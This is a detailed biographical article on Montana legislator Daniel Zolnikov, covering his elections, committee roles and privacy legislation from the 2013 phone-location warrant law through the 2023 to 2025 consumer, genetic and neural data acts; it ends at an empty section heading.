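# Daniel Zolnikov, Montana legislator on privacy and technology

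## Education, elections and committee work

Daniel Zolnikov is a Republican from Billings who served in the Montana House from 2013 to 2020 and has served in the Montana Senate since January 2023. He became known for his work on digital privacy. In 2013 he sponsored a law requiring government agencies to get a search warrant before collecting a phone's location. In 2023 he sponsored Montana's Consumer Data Privacy Act, which gives residents rights over personal data held by companies. He also sponsored the Right to Compute Act of 2025, which limits government restrictions on the lawful private use of computers and AI.

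### A part-time legislature

Montana's 100 representatives and 50 senators meet in regular session for at most 90 days, in the first months of each odd-numbered year. They then return to their other jobs, apart from occasional meetings of interim committees, which study problems and prepare bills for the next session. They receive $104.86 for each legislative day plus a daily allowance of $171, according to *Daniel Zolnikov* in Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections.

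Representatives are elected every two years. Senators serve four-year terms, with half of the seats up at each election, according to the Montana Legislature's *Senate* page. The state constitution limits a member to eight years in the same chamber in any 16-year period, but someone who reaches the limit in the House may run for the Senate.

By the Montana Legislature's own count, members requested 4,495 bill drafts for the 2025 session, introduced 1,759 bills and resolutions, and adopted 950 of them, more than ten for every day of a full-length session. In 2013 they adopted 525. Nobody can study that many measures closely, so a member who knows one subject well, as Zolnikov knew energy and technology, can get many bills on it passed.

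### Education and jobs

Zolnikov was born in 1987 and finished high school in 2005 in Roundup, a small town north of Billings. He graduated from the University of Montana in 2010 with majors in information systems, marketing and management, and completed an MBA there in 2019 while serving in the House. Both degrees appear in his official biography in *Lawmakers of Montana*, the Montana Legislative Services Division's directory of members for the 2025 session. Vote Smart, a nonprofit that compiles records on candidates, also lists a 2015 certificate in energy policy planning from the University of Idaho.

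His first job after college, in 2010 and 2011, was as an implementation consultant at Fast Enterprises, which supplies software to government agencies. Since then he has run his own firm, Zolnikov Consulting, and has also managed sales and marketing for a Billings start-up. In *About Daniel*, the biography on his website, he describes his work outside politics as coaching, consulting and energy development.

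His work in energy development overlaps with the committee work that has taken up much of his career. Such overlap is fairly ordinary in a part-time legislature. In 2025, for example, a rancher chaired the Senate's agriculture committee and an accountant chaired its taxation committee.

### Four terms in the House

Zolnikov was 25 when he won House District 47 in November 2012. He took office in January 2013, moved to District 45 at the next election and was re-elected there twice. The table gives his main races. The figures come from Ballotpedia, except those for 2026, which come from the official count, the Montana Secretary of State's *2026 Legislative Primary Election Canvass* (2026).

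| Year | Contest | Votes for Zolnikov | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | House District 47, general election | 2,930 (57.3%) | Dale Rumph (D), 2,182 |
| 2014 | House District 45, general election | 2,494 (72%) | Stephen Hoklin (D), 971 |
| 2016 | House District 45, general election | 3,305 (69.5%) | Ken Crouch (D), 1,453 |
| 2018 | House District 45, general election | 3,150 (66.8%) | Danny Choriki (D), 1,563 |
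| 2020 | Public Service Commission District 2, Republican primary | 12,130 (30.8%) | Tony O'Donnell, 14,281; Kirk Bushman, 13,036 |
| 2022 | Senate District 22, general election | 4,853 (65.7%) | Terry Dennis (D), 2,529 |
| 2026 | Senate District 22, Republican primary | 2,587 | None |

None of his general elections after the first was close. John Bedford is the only Republican who has challenged him in a legislative primary, and Zolnikov beat him by 1,212 votes to 709 in 2016. Ballotpedia records $102,874 in contributions across his five winning legislative races, or about $20,000 each.

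Zolnikov's 2012 platform was conventional for a Montana Republican. On a campaign page headed "Other Issues", he promised to prevent tax increases, limit the growth of state government, protect gun rights and allow the safe extraction of natural resources. The page did not mention digital privacy. In 2016 he endorsed Gary Johnson, the Libertarian Party's candidate, for president. In a 2018 Ballotpedia questionnaire, he named energy, technology and data policy, and economic development as his three priorities.

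Zolnikov chaired the House committee on energy, technology and federal relations from 2017 to 2020. He told Ballotpedia that he liked it because it was "much less political" than other committees and let members concentrate on policy. The committee covered industries from power to telecommunications. On his campaign site, he describes more than six years of committee work on energy and technology policy, including his limits on government access to digital information.

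Zolnikov claims two main achievements in energy law from those years. One was reforming the procurement and solicitation rules that utilities follow to obtain new supplies of electricity. He says he wanted to make the process fair and competitive while trying to preserve Montana's position as an energy exporter. A monopoly utility that needs more power can build a plant or buy from someone else, and its customers pay either way. In a competitive solicitation, the utility announces what it needs and outside developers bid, which lets regulators compare those bids with the utility's own proposal.

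The other law concerned smart meters, which record a household's electricity use at short intervals and send the readings to the utility. Such frequent readings can show when people are at home and when they sleep. Under the law, as Zolnikov describes it, the data belong to the customer. This small measure rests on the same idea as his later consumer privacy laws, that a company does not own information about a person just because it collected it.

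### The break in service, 2020 to 2022

Zolnikov could not run for the House again in 2020, because his fourth two-year term would bring him to the eight-year limit. He ran instead for the Public Service Commission, the elected body that regulates utility rates in Montana. This was an obvious next step after four years chairing the energy committee, but the electorate was far larger, with 39,447 votes cast in the commission primary of 2 June 2020 compared with 1,614 in his last House primary. He came third, 2,151 votes behind the incumbent, Tony O'Donnell, who went on to keep the seat.

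In September 2020 Zolnikov resigned from the House to take a job with an energy company. The Yellowstone County Commission appointed his wife, Katie Zolnikov, to serve out the term, and she took the seat in October.

Zolnikov writes on his website that he entered the Senate "after terming out of the House". This omits his resignation but is not wrong, because the term limit had already kept him off the 2020 House ballot. He resigned a few months before his term was due to end in January 2021, with no regular session left. The resignation probably explains why his official biography ends his House service in 2020, while Ballotpedia and Vote Smart count the term through to 2021.

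The session he did miss was that of 2021, when he held no office.

### In the Senate

Zolnikov returned to the legislature in November 2022, winning Senate District 22 with almost two thirds of the vote, and took office on 2 January 2023. The district then covered northeast Billings. Under the map redrawn in 2023, it covers north Billings and Shepherd, a community outside the city.

In 2023, his first Senate session, Zolnikov was vice chair of the taxation committee and a member of Energy and Telecommunications, which Walt Sales chaired (Montana Legislature, *2023 Senate Committees*, 2023). Several of his bills that year dealt with tax administration, such as the time limits for income tax refunds. Senate Bill 245, which opened commercially zoned city land to apartments and mixed-use buildings, passed a Senate vote 49 to 0. By his own count, he passed 15 bills in 2023, including one that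 simplified the process for building transmission lines and pipelines. The *2023 Capitol Tracker*, a database of bills and votes from the news organisation Montana Free Press, lists him as the sponsor of 21 bills and resolutions.

*Highlights from the 68th Montana Legislature (2023-2024) Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden, Wiseman and Higginson-Rollins, 2025) ranks Zolnikov fifth among Senate Republicans. Its scores combine fifteen metrics covering how many bills each member sponsored, how far the bills advanced and how substantial they were, and are scaled so that the average senator gets 1.0. Zolnikov scored 2.21 without chairing a committee, compared with an average of 1.26 for the majority party and 1.55 for committee chairs. The scores do not assess the merits of the legislation.

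Volden and colleagues also list him among five first-term senators who exceeded expectations, though all five had already served in the House, Zolnikov for nearly eight years.

Before the 2025 session, Senate Republicans chose Zolnikov as one of four majority whips, who round up votes for the party, as Miller reported in *Regier chosen as Senate President; McGillvray to be majority leader*. They also put him on the Committee on Committees, which picks committee chairs and assigns senators to committees. He had served on it in 2023 too. For 2025 he was assigned to chair Energy and Telecommunications, and the Montana Legislature's *2025 Senate Committees* also lists him on Business, Labor and Economic Affairs; Natural Resources; and Legislative Administration. Between sessions he has sat on the interim Energy and Technology committee and on a council that plans the legislature's information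 technology, according to the Montana Legislative Services Division's *Interim Committees 2025-2026* (2025).

Zolnikov made 149 bill draft requests for the 2025 session, the third most of any legislator, according to the Montana Legislature's *Counts of Bill Draft Requests by Legislator, 2025 Session* (2025). The median member made about 16. Requests are easy to make, however, and most never become bills. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* lists 38 bills and resolutions under his name, including routine business such as five resolutions confirming the governor's appointees to energy boards. Another resolution, SJ 21, set up a study of interstate power grid development.

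Montana Free Press also reported in June 2025 that one lawmaker had passed 30 bills that year. It links the story from the profiles of both Zolnikov and Senator Greg Hertz, so the lawmaker may not be Zolnikov. At least six of Zolnikov's 38 measures were resolutions, and one of his bills died in its first committee. At most 31 could have become law, so he would have needed to pass nearly all of them. Hertz, who got 33 bills into law in the previous session, is at least as likely to be the lawmaker.

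Republicans held 32 of the 50 Senate seats in the 2025 session, but they split, and the more conservative members felt shut out of the big decisions, including the budget. Zolnikov shared their frustration. He spoke against adjourning when the Senate moved to do so five days early, and Drew, Hansen and Szpaller quote him as telling colleagues, "I don't think we've even showed up."

His voting record suggests that his party changed more than he did. He voted with the majority of Democrats 66% of the time in 2023, when the Senate Republican average was 57%, and 63% of the time in 2025, when the average was 66%. His agreement with most Republicans was 90% in 2023 and 91% in 2025. (The percentages overlap because the two parties agree on many bills.) In 2023 he joined 27 other Republicans and two Democrats in voting for SB 419, which banned TikTok in Montana. That vote seems at odds with his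 reputation as a defender of technology, but the bill's backers defended it as protection for users' data, which may explain why a privacy advocate supported it.

Zolnikov ran for a second Senate term in 2026. He was the only candidate from any party listed for District 22 in the June primary canvass, and he received 2,587 votes. He very likely won the general election on 3 November, since no other candidate had advanced from a primary, though an independent or write-in candidate could have run against him. On 11 November House Republicans chose Katie Zolnikov as speaker for the 2027 session, making her the first woman elected to the post in Montana, as Eavis, Lutey and Lloyd (2026) reported in *Republicans elect Rep. Katie Zolnikov Montana's first female Speaker of the House*.

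His present term ends on 4 January 2027. The Committee on Committees appoints the energy chair, so re-election alone would not return him to that post. A full second term would run to January 2031, when he would reach the eight-year limit in the Senate too.

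## Laws limiting government access to digital data, 2013 to 2019

Zolnikov's interest in privacy began with the data companies collect rather than with the police. He told the interviewer Wallace in *Data Rights as Law* that data rights had always concerned him, but that a friend suggested he legislate. The friend was a "white hat" hacker, someone who breaks into computer systems to help their owners fix them, and wanted a law making personal data belong to the person it described. Zolnikov said his degree in information systems helped him see both the benefits and the dangers of large-scale data collection. He stressed the political danger. J. Edgar Hoover, the long-serving FBI director, had used the pasts of Martin Luther King and politicians against them, and Zolnikov feared that modern records would make this far easier.

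He gave the technology site Mashable a more personal reason, tracing his "pro-rights" views to his grandparents, who had left Russia for Iran to escape communism. TheBlaze's *Meet the Montana Lawmaker Who's Been Called 'The Face of Online Privacy'* repeats this account.

### The consumer bill that failed

Zolnikov's first attempt at a privacy law was HB 400 of 2013. He drafted it with Eric Fulton, a professional hacker who was probably the friend in question, and others from LMG Security, a Missoula firm. Fulton gave the example of a supermarket discount card in Havre Daily News' *Data security advocates gearing up for battle to protect personal information* (2013). The store could sell the card's purchase records to an insurer, which could then raise a customer's rates for buying three pints of ice cream a week.

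The Montana Legislature's *House Bill No. 400* (2013) would generally have required businesses and government agencies to get a person's written consent to collect personal information. People who withdrew consent could have had the information erased within 60 days. The bill would also have barred a business from charging people more for refusing consent, or from turning them away unless it needed the information.

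When the House business committee heard the bill on 12 February, Fulton and Niki Zupanic of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) spoke for it and fifteen people spoke against it, according to the Montana House Committee on Business and Labor's *Minutes* (2013). The opponents represented banks, insurers, hospitals, retailers, phone companies, newspapers, prosecutors and police chiefs.

Glenn Oppel of the Montana Chamber of Commerce had already complained of "20 pages of new code" and proposed a study between sessions. The bankers' association pointed out that banks already followed state and federal privacy rules. Zolnikov replied that the industries knew how the bill would affect them and wanted a study only to gain time for lobbying. He may have been right about the motive, but a 90-day session left little time to consider a 20-page bill covering nearly every business in the state.

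HB 400 never left the committee. Zolnikov told Wallace that opponents had labelled privacy bills anti-business and that experienced legislators did not know the industry well enough to take a firm stand. He did not get a general consumer privacy law passed until 2023.

### HB 603, the location law

Anders Blewett, a Democratic state senator, then suggested a narrower idea to Zolnikov: limiting government access to the location of mobile phones. HB 603 covered only location, which had been one of many kinds of personal information in HB 400, and put no duties on private companies.

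Most of the opposition disappeared. At the House hearing on HB 603 on 22 March, the only opponent was a lobbyist for car dealers and property insurers, according to the Montana House Committee on Judiciary's *Minutes* (2013), which list speakers but not their arguments. The county prosecutors' representative had spoken against a drone bill in the same room that morning but did not testify on HB 603. Nobody opposed the bill at the Senate hearing.

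The rule itself is one sentence long. A state or local government body may not obtain the location information of an electronic device without a search warrant. The Montana Legislature's *House Bill No. 603* (2013) defines location information broadly, as anything about a device's whereabouts that comes from operating the device. An agency can do without a warrant in four situations:

- the owner has reported the device stolen;
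- the user has called for emergency services;
- the owner or user has given informed consent;
- there is a possible threat to someone's life.

The last exception is the loosest. The bill originally required an "immediate" threat, and the House changed the word to "possible".

An agency that breaks the rule faces a civil fine of at most $50, so the main deterrent is the loss of the evidence. Location data obtained unlawfully is inadmissible in civil, criminal and administrative proceedings, and police cannot use it to justify a later search warrant. The House version had left out criminal proceedings, where the ban matters most. On 16 April the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 12 to 0 for Blewett's motion to add the word "criminal", according to the Montana Senate Committee on Judiciary's *Minutes* (2013).

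The committee's version also applied to "any public agency", which might have been read to include federal agencies. The final text went back to "state or local", so the law does not bind the FBI.

The House passed the bill 90 to 9 on 3 April 2013, and the Senate passed it 49 to 0 on 18 April. Two days later the House accepted the Senate's amendments 96 to 4, with three Republicans and one Democrat against, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2013). Governor Steve Bullock, a Democrat, signed the bill on 6 May.

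### What the law changed

A mobile phone regularly connects to nearby towers, and the company's records of those connections show roughly where the phone's owner has been. Before 2013, police could often get such records without a warrant. The federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 let them get a court order by showing reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant to an investigation. That is a lower standard than probable cause, which requires good reason to believe a search will turn up evidence of a crime. The US Justice Department relied on the "third-party doctrine", under which people lose their constitutional expectation of privacy in information they hand to a company.

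Through public records requests, the ACLU had found that some police agencies in every region of the country already got warrants before tracking phones, but others did not. HB 603 made warrants a statewide requirement in Montana. According to the ACLU, it was the first state law to require a warrant for location tracking in general, although a few states had laws on GPS trackers alone. Maine passed a similar law soon afterwards.

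The US Supreme Court took up the question five years later in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Federal agents had used court orders under the 1986 act to obtain 127 days of phone location records on Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect. The Court ruled 5 to 4 that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain such records.

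Montana's HB 603 covers more than the Supreme Court's ruling in Carpenter v. United States. The Court held that obtaining seven days of past location records was a search, but did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period or tracking a phone live would be. HB 603 has no minimum period and applies to live tracking. Its evidence rule is also stricter as written, because it has no good-faith exception. An appeals court upheld Carpenter's conviction because it found that the agents had relied in good faith on the law at the time.

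The Supreme Court's ruling binds federal agents as well as Montana's police, and no legislature can repeal it. Even without HB 603, Montana's police would have needed a warrant since 2018 for a week of phone company records, so the state law now matters mainly for live tracking and records covering shorter periods.

### Reporters' communications, 2015

Montana already had a shield law that protected journalists from subpoenas for their sources. But the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explained that the law did not address subpoenas to the companies that carried a reporter's messages. An agency that could not demand a reporter's notes might have asked an email provider for them. "When it's on a Gmail server it's not your information anymore," Zolnikov told Baumann of the Associated Press.

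HB 207 of 2015 bars government bodies from requesting or requiring privileged news information from electronic communication services. The Montana Legislature's *House Bill No. 207* (2015) lists Zolnikov as the only sponsor. Courthouse News reported that both judiciary committees approved it unanimously, the House passed it 90 to 7 and the Senate 47 to 1, and Bullock signed it on 9 April.

In an email to the journalism institute Poynter (2015), Zolnikov said his privacy work had led him to the subject because whistleblowers were easy to find if digital messages were not private.

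### Devices and messages, 2015 to 2017

Two of his other bills failed that year. HB 444 would have required a warrant for emails and texts held by service providers, and HB 445 would have required one to search a phone or other device. Both passed the House by wide margins. In the Senate, Ole Olson of the Montana Department of Justice argued that HB 444 was unnecessary because federal law already required warrants for the content of messages and his office got them. Zupanic answered that federal law and court rulings offered little protection, according to MTPR's *Senators Hear Digital Privacy Bills At Montana Legislature* (2015). The wording of the federal statute supported her point, since the 1986 act required a warrant only for messages stored for 180 days or less. A Senate committee nevertheless tabled HB 444 after police groups lobbied against it, according to the Tenth Amendment Center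 (2015), which campaigns to limit federal power.

Zolnikov brought both ideas back in 2017 with Bryce Bennett, a Missoula Democrat whose own consumer privacy bill had died in 2011. Both men are named on all three main privacy bills from that session.

**HB 147** requires state and local agencies to get a warrant, based on probable cause, before obtaining data stored on an electronic device. The Supreme Court had already required warrants for searching the phones of people under arrest, in *Riley v. California* (2014). HB 147 extended the requirement to laptops, tablets, watches and other connected devices. Zolnikov told Siebert (2017), in *Montana lawmakers tackle privacy protection in digital age*, that he had been looking at a heart monitor with GPS that, though not a phone, could reveal a lot about him. Agencies don't need a warrant if the owner or an authorised user consents, if there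 is an emergency, if the device was found in a prison, or if courts already recognise an exception.

The state Justice Department, the county attorneys and the police associations opposed the bill. They argued mainly that a warrant was more invasive than an investigative subpoena, which a judge issues at a prosecutor's request and which Montana's investigators were using to get data from devices. According to Wilson (2017), in *Balancing Privacy Interests and Investigatory Interests*, opponents said that a subpoena was limited to specific information and gave the owner notice and a chance to object, while a warrant could give investigators access to the whole device. They also warned that a Montana warrant loses much of its force once a suspect takes the device out of the state. Wilson answers that the same is true of a car or a backpack, and that prosecutors can get an ordinary subpoena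 on much weaker grounds than a warrant.

The bill passed the Senate 48 to 1 and the House, on the final vote, 96 to 2. As introduced, it would have made unlawfully obtained evidence inadmissible. The enacted version instead lets the attorney general, who heads the department that had opposed the bill, sue an agency to make it comply.

**HB 148** covers messages held by service providers, and it kept a ban on unlawfully obtained evidence. An agency must show a court probable cause before it can compel a provider to hand over the contents of a customer's communications. The agency must also notify the customer, but a court can delay the notice for up to a year, and extend the delay, if notice might endanger someone or damage the investigation.

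The opponents of HB 147 also opposed this bill, but this time the two sides compromised. The Senate let agencies use investigative subpoenas as well as warrants, and the ACLU accepted this provided that subpoenas also required probable cause, according to the ACLU of Montana's *2017 Montana Legislative Summary* (2017). Wilson had suggested a similar solution for HB 147.

Bullock then declined to sign until legislators strengthened the probable cause language and dealt with data stored abroad. Zolnikov agreed, although earlier drafts had contained some of what the governor wanted (Calvan, 2017, *Bullock Wants More in Electronic Privacy Bill*). Bullock signed the revised bill on 3 May.

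HB 148 protects only the content of messages, so it does not require a warrant for a provider's list of the people someone has emailed. HB 147 covers the same list when it is on a laptop.

### Licence-plate readers

Automated licence-plate readers photograph passing cars and can build a record of where each one has been. Police in many states used them by 2017, but Montana's did not. **HB 149** was meant to restrict the readers before they came into use there, by prohibiting state and local agencies from using them on public highways except for purposes such as parking enforcement and truck weighing.

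Steve Fitzpatrick, a Republican representative and lawyer who had opposed a similar bill in 2015, told Siebert that a license plate in a public place was not private and that legislators should not regulate "everything to death". Mark Murphy, the lobbyist for prosecutors and police chiefs, said that such tools helped to solve crimes. Zolnikov responded by pointing to the drivers who were not suspects, citing an ACLU finding that only a tiny fraction of scans served purposes such as finding vehicles involved in criminal investigations.

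The House Judiciary Committee added a broad exception for the police. Under the Montana Legislature's *House Bill No. 149* (2017), police may use license plate readers to look for stolen cars, missing or wanted people, and vehicles that were near a recent crime and may be connected to it. They must publish a policy, audit their use of the readers every year and keep a record of who looks at the data. A match alone does not justify stopping a car. Police must delete the data after 90 days unless they obtain a warrant or file a sworn request to preserve it.

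The final bill mostly regulates police use of the readers rather than prohibiting it. The Senate passed it 48 to 1, and Bullock signed it and HB 147 on 14 April 2017. The rule remains in Montana's 2025 code.

A fourth bill from that session, HB 146, limited police roadblocks. It had the support of the Montana Highway Patrol.

### Student data, 2019

HB 745 of 2019 protects pupils from marketing that uses personal information gathered through online education, and sets terms for school districts' contracts with companies that manage pupil records. The primary sponsor was Andrea Olsen, a Democrat, and Zolnikov's name appears second on the bill, according to LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* (2019). The House passed it 81 to 18, and all the votes against it came from Republicans.

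Zolnikov does not claim it as his own. The list on his website, *Major Legislation Sponsored and Passed*, omits it, and *Montana Leads The Nation On Digital And Biometric Privacy* (Zolnikov, 2023) includes it among the things that "we've" done. The education data bill he did carry in 2019, HB 619, allowed state agencies to share records to compare classroom and workforce results if they protected and later deleted the data.

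### National attention

HB 603 became law a month before Edward Snowden disclosed surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and the timing drew national attention to a small state's law. The Wall Street Journal covered it in June 2013. In July the Atlantic Wire ran a headline advising readers who did not want the government to spy on them to move to Montana. In August Mashable called Zolnikov, then 26, "the face of online privacy rights in the U.S.", and he spoke at DEF CON, a large hackers' conference. TheBlaze noted that he used the attention to raise money for his re-election.

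Zolnikov makes stronger claims about his record than most outside admirers do. Poynter wrote that Montana offered the most protection for a reporter's electronic records, while on his website he calls HB 207 the nation's strongest press freedom law of any kind. In the abstract of a later talk, he is described as "the nation's leading politician regarding privacy and surveillance" who "prevailed against law enforcement groups". He did prevail in 2017, but only after the police had won concessions on subpoenas and an exception for plate readers.

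On his website, Daniel Zolnikov lists a place among the policymakers in Forbes's "30 Under 30" and the Montana Library Association's Intellectual Freedom Award. The association had worked with him, sending two representatives to testify for HB 147 and HB 148 in January 2017.

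## Laws on consumer, genetic and neural data, 2023 to 2025

Most of the privacy laws Zolnikov passed in the House restrained government, and by the time he reached the Senate, a constitutional amendment had made them hard for a later legislature to undo. The legislature proposed the amendment in 2021, while he was out of office, and 82% of voters approved it. It requires the government to get a warrant for private electronic communications. Zolnikov told a Vermont committee in April 2024 that his own statutes, starting with the 2013 phone-location law, had already put that rule into effect. *In the Trenches with State Policymakers Working to Pass Data Privacy Laws* (Lennett, 2024) includes the testimony.

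In 2023 he returned to the subject of his failed 2013 bill, what companies may do with information about their customers. He treats it as a question of property. He said in an interview for American Thinker's *Montana* that companies can innovate as they please "as long as you're not crossing my property lines", and that using his data without his consent crosses them. His laws apply that idea unevenly. A company needs consent before it uses someone's genetic or neural data, but it can use most other personal data until the person objects.

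### The Consumer Data Privacy Act

Governor Greg Gianforte, a Republican, signed SB 384 on 19 May 2023, and it took effect on 1 October 2024. As passed, it covered a company that did business in Montana or aimed its products at Montanans, if the company also met one of two conditions, which Sullivan (2024), in *Legislation summary on consumer privacy bill*, sets out for a legislative committee:

- it handled the personal data of at least 50,000 Montana residents, not counting data used only to complete a payment; or
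- it handled the data of at least 25,000 residents and made more than a quarter of its gross revenue from selling personal data.

Residents can find out whether a company holds data about them, see it, correct it and have it deleted. They can also get a copy of the data they supplied and take it to another company. They can opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and fully automated decisions with serious consequences, such as the refusal of a loan. Companies must get consent before processing "sensitive" data, including health diagnoses, religious beliefs and precise location.

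Eric Fulton's 2013 example of a supermarket discount card shows how this works. Suppose a chain holds purchase records for 60,000 Montana cardholders, and one of them asks to see hers. The chain has 45 days to answer, or 90 if the request is complicated, and cannot charge for her first request in a year. She finds her weekly ice cream purchases and an old address. She can correct the address, have the purchase records deleted, or forbid the chain to sell them to an insurer. She can also turn on Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that sends each website she visits a request not to sell her data. Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy group, stressed that companies must honour this signal. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Effective October 1st Montana's New Consumer Data Protections Law* (2024) quotes Zolnikov as saying that with the setting, people "don't have to do it on a thousand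 different websites".

If the chain refuses her request, she can appeal to the company and then complain to the state attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so she cannot sue under it. If she never asks, the chain can keep selling her purchase history, whereas the 2013 bill would have required her consent first. The present law also lets stores reserve discounts for members of a voluntary club card programme.

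The act also protects people only as consumers, which leaves a sizeable gap in an agricultural state. Sullivan wrote her memo because legislators had asked about the data that modern farm machinery collects on planting and harvests. She concluded that the act probably does not cover this data, since farmers gather it for business.

### How Zolnikov negotiated the bill

Zolnikov is the main source for what happened in private. *How Montana Passed Strongest Privacy* (Politico, 2023) reported that local technology lobbyists approached him in the summer of 2022 at the Governor's Cup, an annual golf tournament, and recommended a bill like Utah's, which followed the industry's own guidelines. Zolnikov preferred Connecticut's law, which he saw as a middle way between California's, which he thought gave government too large a role, and Utah's, which he thought was too weak.

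After his election that November, a local lobbyist introduced him to TechNet and the State Privacy and Security Coalition, national groups whose members include Google and Amazon. In December and January they asked for three main changes:

- removing the single browser opt-out;
- always giving companies a period to correct a violation before the state could act;
- counting a transfer of data as a "sale" only if money changed hands.

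Zolnikov accepted the first two and refused the third, which would have let companies trade data for other benefits without restriction. He told the Vermont committee that the lobbyists had presented their requests as technical fixes, and that he was carrying about 20 bills without personal staff. The Senate passed the weakened version in early March.

Zolnikov changed his mind after watching a Maryland hearing at which Andrew Kingman, who represented the State Privacy and Security Coalition, told legislators that his group would accept the Connecticut model. By Zolnikov's account, Kingman had spent the winter urging him to abandon that model as too hard to comply with.

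Kingman did not address the discrepancy when Politico asked about it, but said his group supported "reasonable and interoperable" state laws. A national company has good reason to want similar rules everywhere, but that does not explain why its lobbyists would promote different models in different states. Zolnikov was not the only legislator to notice the pattern. New Jersey State Senator Raj Mukherji told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the industry had offered Connecticut's law as the weaker alternative to his bill.

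Zolnikov called Matt Schwartz, a Consumer Reports analyst who had written a detailed critique of the bill, and they planned amendments for the House. These restored the browser opt-out, set the correction period to end in April 2026 and lowered the main threshold from 100,000 residents to 50,000. Schwartz also objected to an exemption for "pseudonymous" data, which identifies a person by something like a device number instead of a name. The exemption would have let companies keep tracking people who had opted out.

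Zolnikov knew the procedure well, and it helped that his wife, Katie Zolnikov, chaired the House committee considering the bill. The committee's Democratic vice chair offered the amendments, which became public only about a day before the vote. A Google lobbyist objected that people might turn on the browser opt-out by accident. By then Zolnikov had stopped talking to the national groups. The bill passed the House 100 to 0 and the Senate 50 to 0.

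*Laboratories of Capture* (Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland, 2026), a study for the campaign group Issue One, treats Montana as a rare exception to the industry's influence over state privacy laws. It found that Google's reported lobbying spending in Montana rose from nothing to $39,411 between the 2021 and 2023 sessions, and Microsoft's rose to $40,000. These totals cover all the companies' lobbying in the state, not just this bill. They are small by national standards; Microsoft spent more than $1 million in Washington State in 2019. The industry may have been easier to resist in Montana partly because it had spent so little there.

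### What privacy groups criticise

Schwartz told Politico that the amendments had turned a weak bill into "something that's OK". Other privacy advocates have criticized it more strongly, mainly because residents cannot sue. At the Vermont hearing, Margaret O'Neil, a Maine legislator, said that three states had passed laws on biometric data, such as fingerprints, and that only the one allowing private lawsuits had been meaningfully enforced.

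Zolnikov told the same committee that he did not want a bill that "would create lawsuits" or that could not pass. He was probably right that a bill allowing lawsuits could not pass. In Kentucky, Senator Whitney Westerfield, also a Republican, offered a right to sue for a court order but not for money, and the industry still refused to negotiate. But Zolnikov's answer does not address O'Neil's objection that a law enforced only by a busy attorney general may have little effect.

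The limit on data collection is also weak. A company may collect what is "reasonably necessary" for the purposes it has disclosed, so one that discloses broad purposes can collect a great deal. Maryland's 2024 law instead limits collection to the data needed to provide the product the customer asked for.

Zolnikov partly agrees with his critics about the size threshold. He said he would have set it lower if he could, and suggested 5,000 to 10,000 customers. He would still exempt the smallest firms, because a start-up that spends its money on lawyers cannot hire engineers, while a large technology company can afford to comply.

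### The 2025 amendments

Zolnikov's SB 297 amended the act in 2025. Gianforte signed the bill on 8 May, as Kelley Drye's *Fragmentation of Privacy Requirements Accelerates as Four States Amend Nascent Laws* (2025) records, and it took effect on 1 October. The table compares the 2023 rules with those in the Montana Legislature's *SB 297* (2025).

| Subject | 2023 act | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
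| Main threshold | 50,000 residents | 25,000 residents |
| Threshold for companies earning over 25% of revenue from data sales | 25,000 residents | 15,000 residents |
| Nonprofit organisations | Exempt | Covered, except those that fight insurance fraud |
| Time to correct a violation before the state acts | 60 days, until April 2026 | No guaranteed period |
| Extra protection for young people | Ages 13 to 15 | Everyone under 18 |

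The attorney general can now seek up to $7,500 for each violation, according to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*. Companies must provide a clear opt-out method outside the privacy notice, since few people would look for it there. When a customer asks for her data, a company must now tell her if it holds sensitive details such as her Social Security number or fingerprint, but must not send her the details themselves, since an impostor might have made the request. Banks, credit unions and insurers remain exempt.

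The 2023 act already required a company to get consent before selling the data of someone it knew to be aged 13 to 15, or using that data for targeted advertising. The amended version also requires consent if the company wilfully disregards the person's age. Companies must now take reasonable care that their online services do not create a "heightened risk of harm" to anyone under 18. The definition of that risk covers unfair treatment, damage to finances or reputation, physical injury, exposure of data in a security breach and offensive intrusions on privacy.

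Cooley's *The Evolving State Privacy Landscape* (2025) notes that the new rules for minors have no size threshold, so they apply to any business that intentionally targets Montanans. They do not require age checks, and a company that makes a reasonable estimate of a user's age is not liable if the estimate is wrong. Adults therefore do not have to identify themselves, but what a company knew about a user's age can be disputed.

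SB 118, a separate 2025 bill on student data, failed. SB 297 did amend the definitions in Montana's existing law on pupils' data.

### Genetic and neural data

SB 351 of 2023, the Genetic Information Privacy Act, is closer to Zolnikov's idea of data as property. Before using a person's genetic data, a company must explain what it does with the data and get the person's consent. It also needs consent to share the data and must delete it on request.

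Zolnikov said drug and technology companies fought the bill. Their objections partly concerned research data with the names removed. He answered on the radio programme Montana Talks that nobody can make DNA anonymous. He said that if someone uploaded his DNA to a genealogy site and it matched a second cousin on each side of his family, they could narrow the search to him and his three siblings. American police have identified murder suspects this way. But the method needs detailed individual data and relatives in the database, so his argument is weaker for research that publishes only averages for large groups.

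Zolnikov overstated the novelty of SB 351 when he wrote that it was the first American law with these protections. In 2021, California passed a law, also called the Genetic Information Privacy Act, that required consumer DNA testing companies to get express consent and to delete data on request.

In 2025 he extended the Montana act to neural data with SB 163. The bill describes neural data as brain activity that an electronic device measures, processes and records, according to Murphy (2025), who covered the session for a University of Montana news service. Companies need express consent to collect, use or disclose it. Zolnikov told senators that advertisers would want such data once products like Elon Musk's Neuralink brain implant reached the market, and that the law should establish before then that "you own your thoughts". The Senate passed the bill unanimously.

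Wearable devices that pick up brain signals are already on sale, but the bill also covers "mental augmentation", such as implants that might one day improve memory. Zolnikov told Pluribus News that if such technology took 20 years to arrive, Montana would be 20 years ahead. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Murphy that she favours laws built on broad principles because laws about specific technologies go out of date. Bills are easier to pass early, when few companies have a business to defend. California and Colorado protected neural data before Montana did.

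Another of his 2025 bills bars medical and research facilities from using genetic sequencing software from hostile nations such as China and requires them to store Montanans' genetic sequences in the United States.

### The privacy caucus

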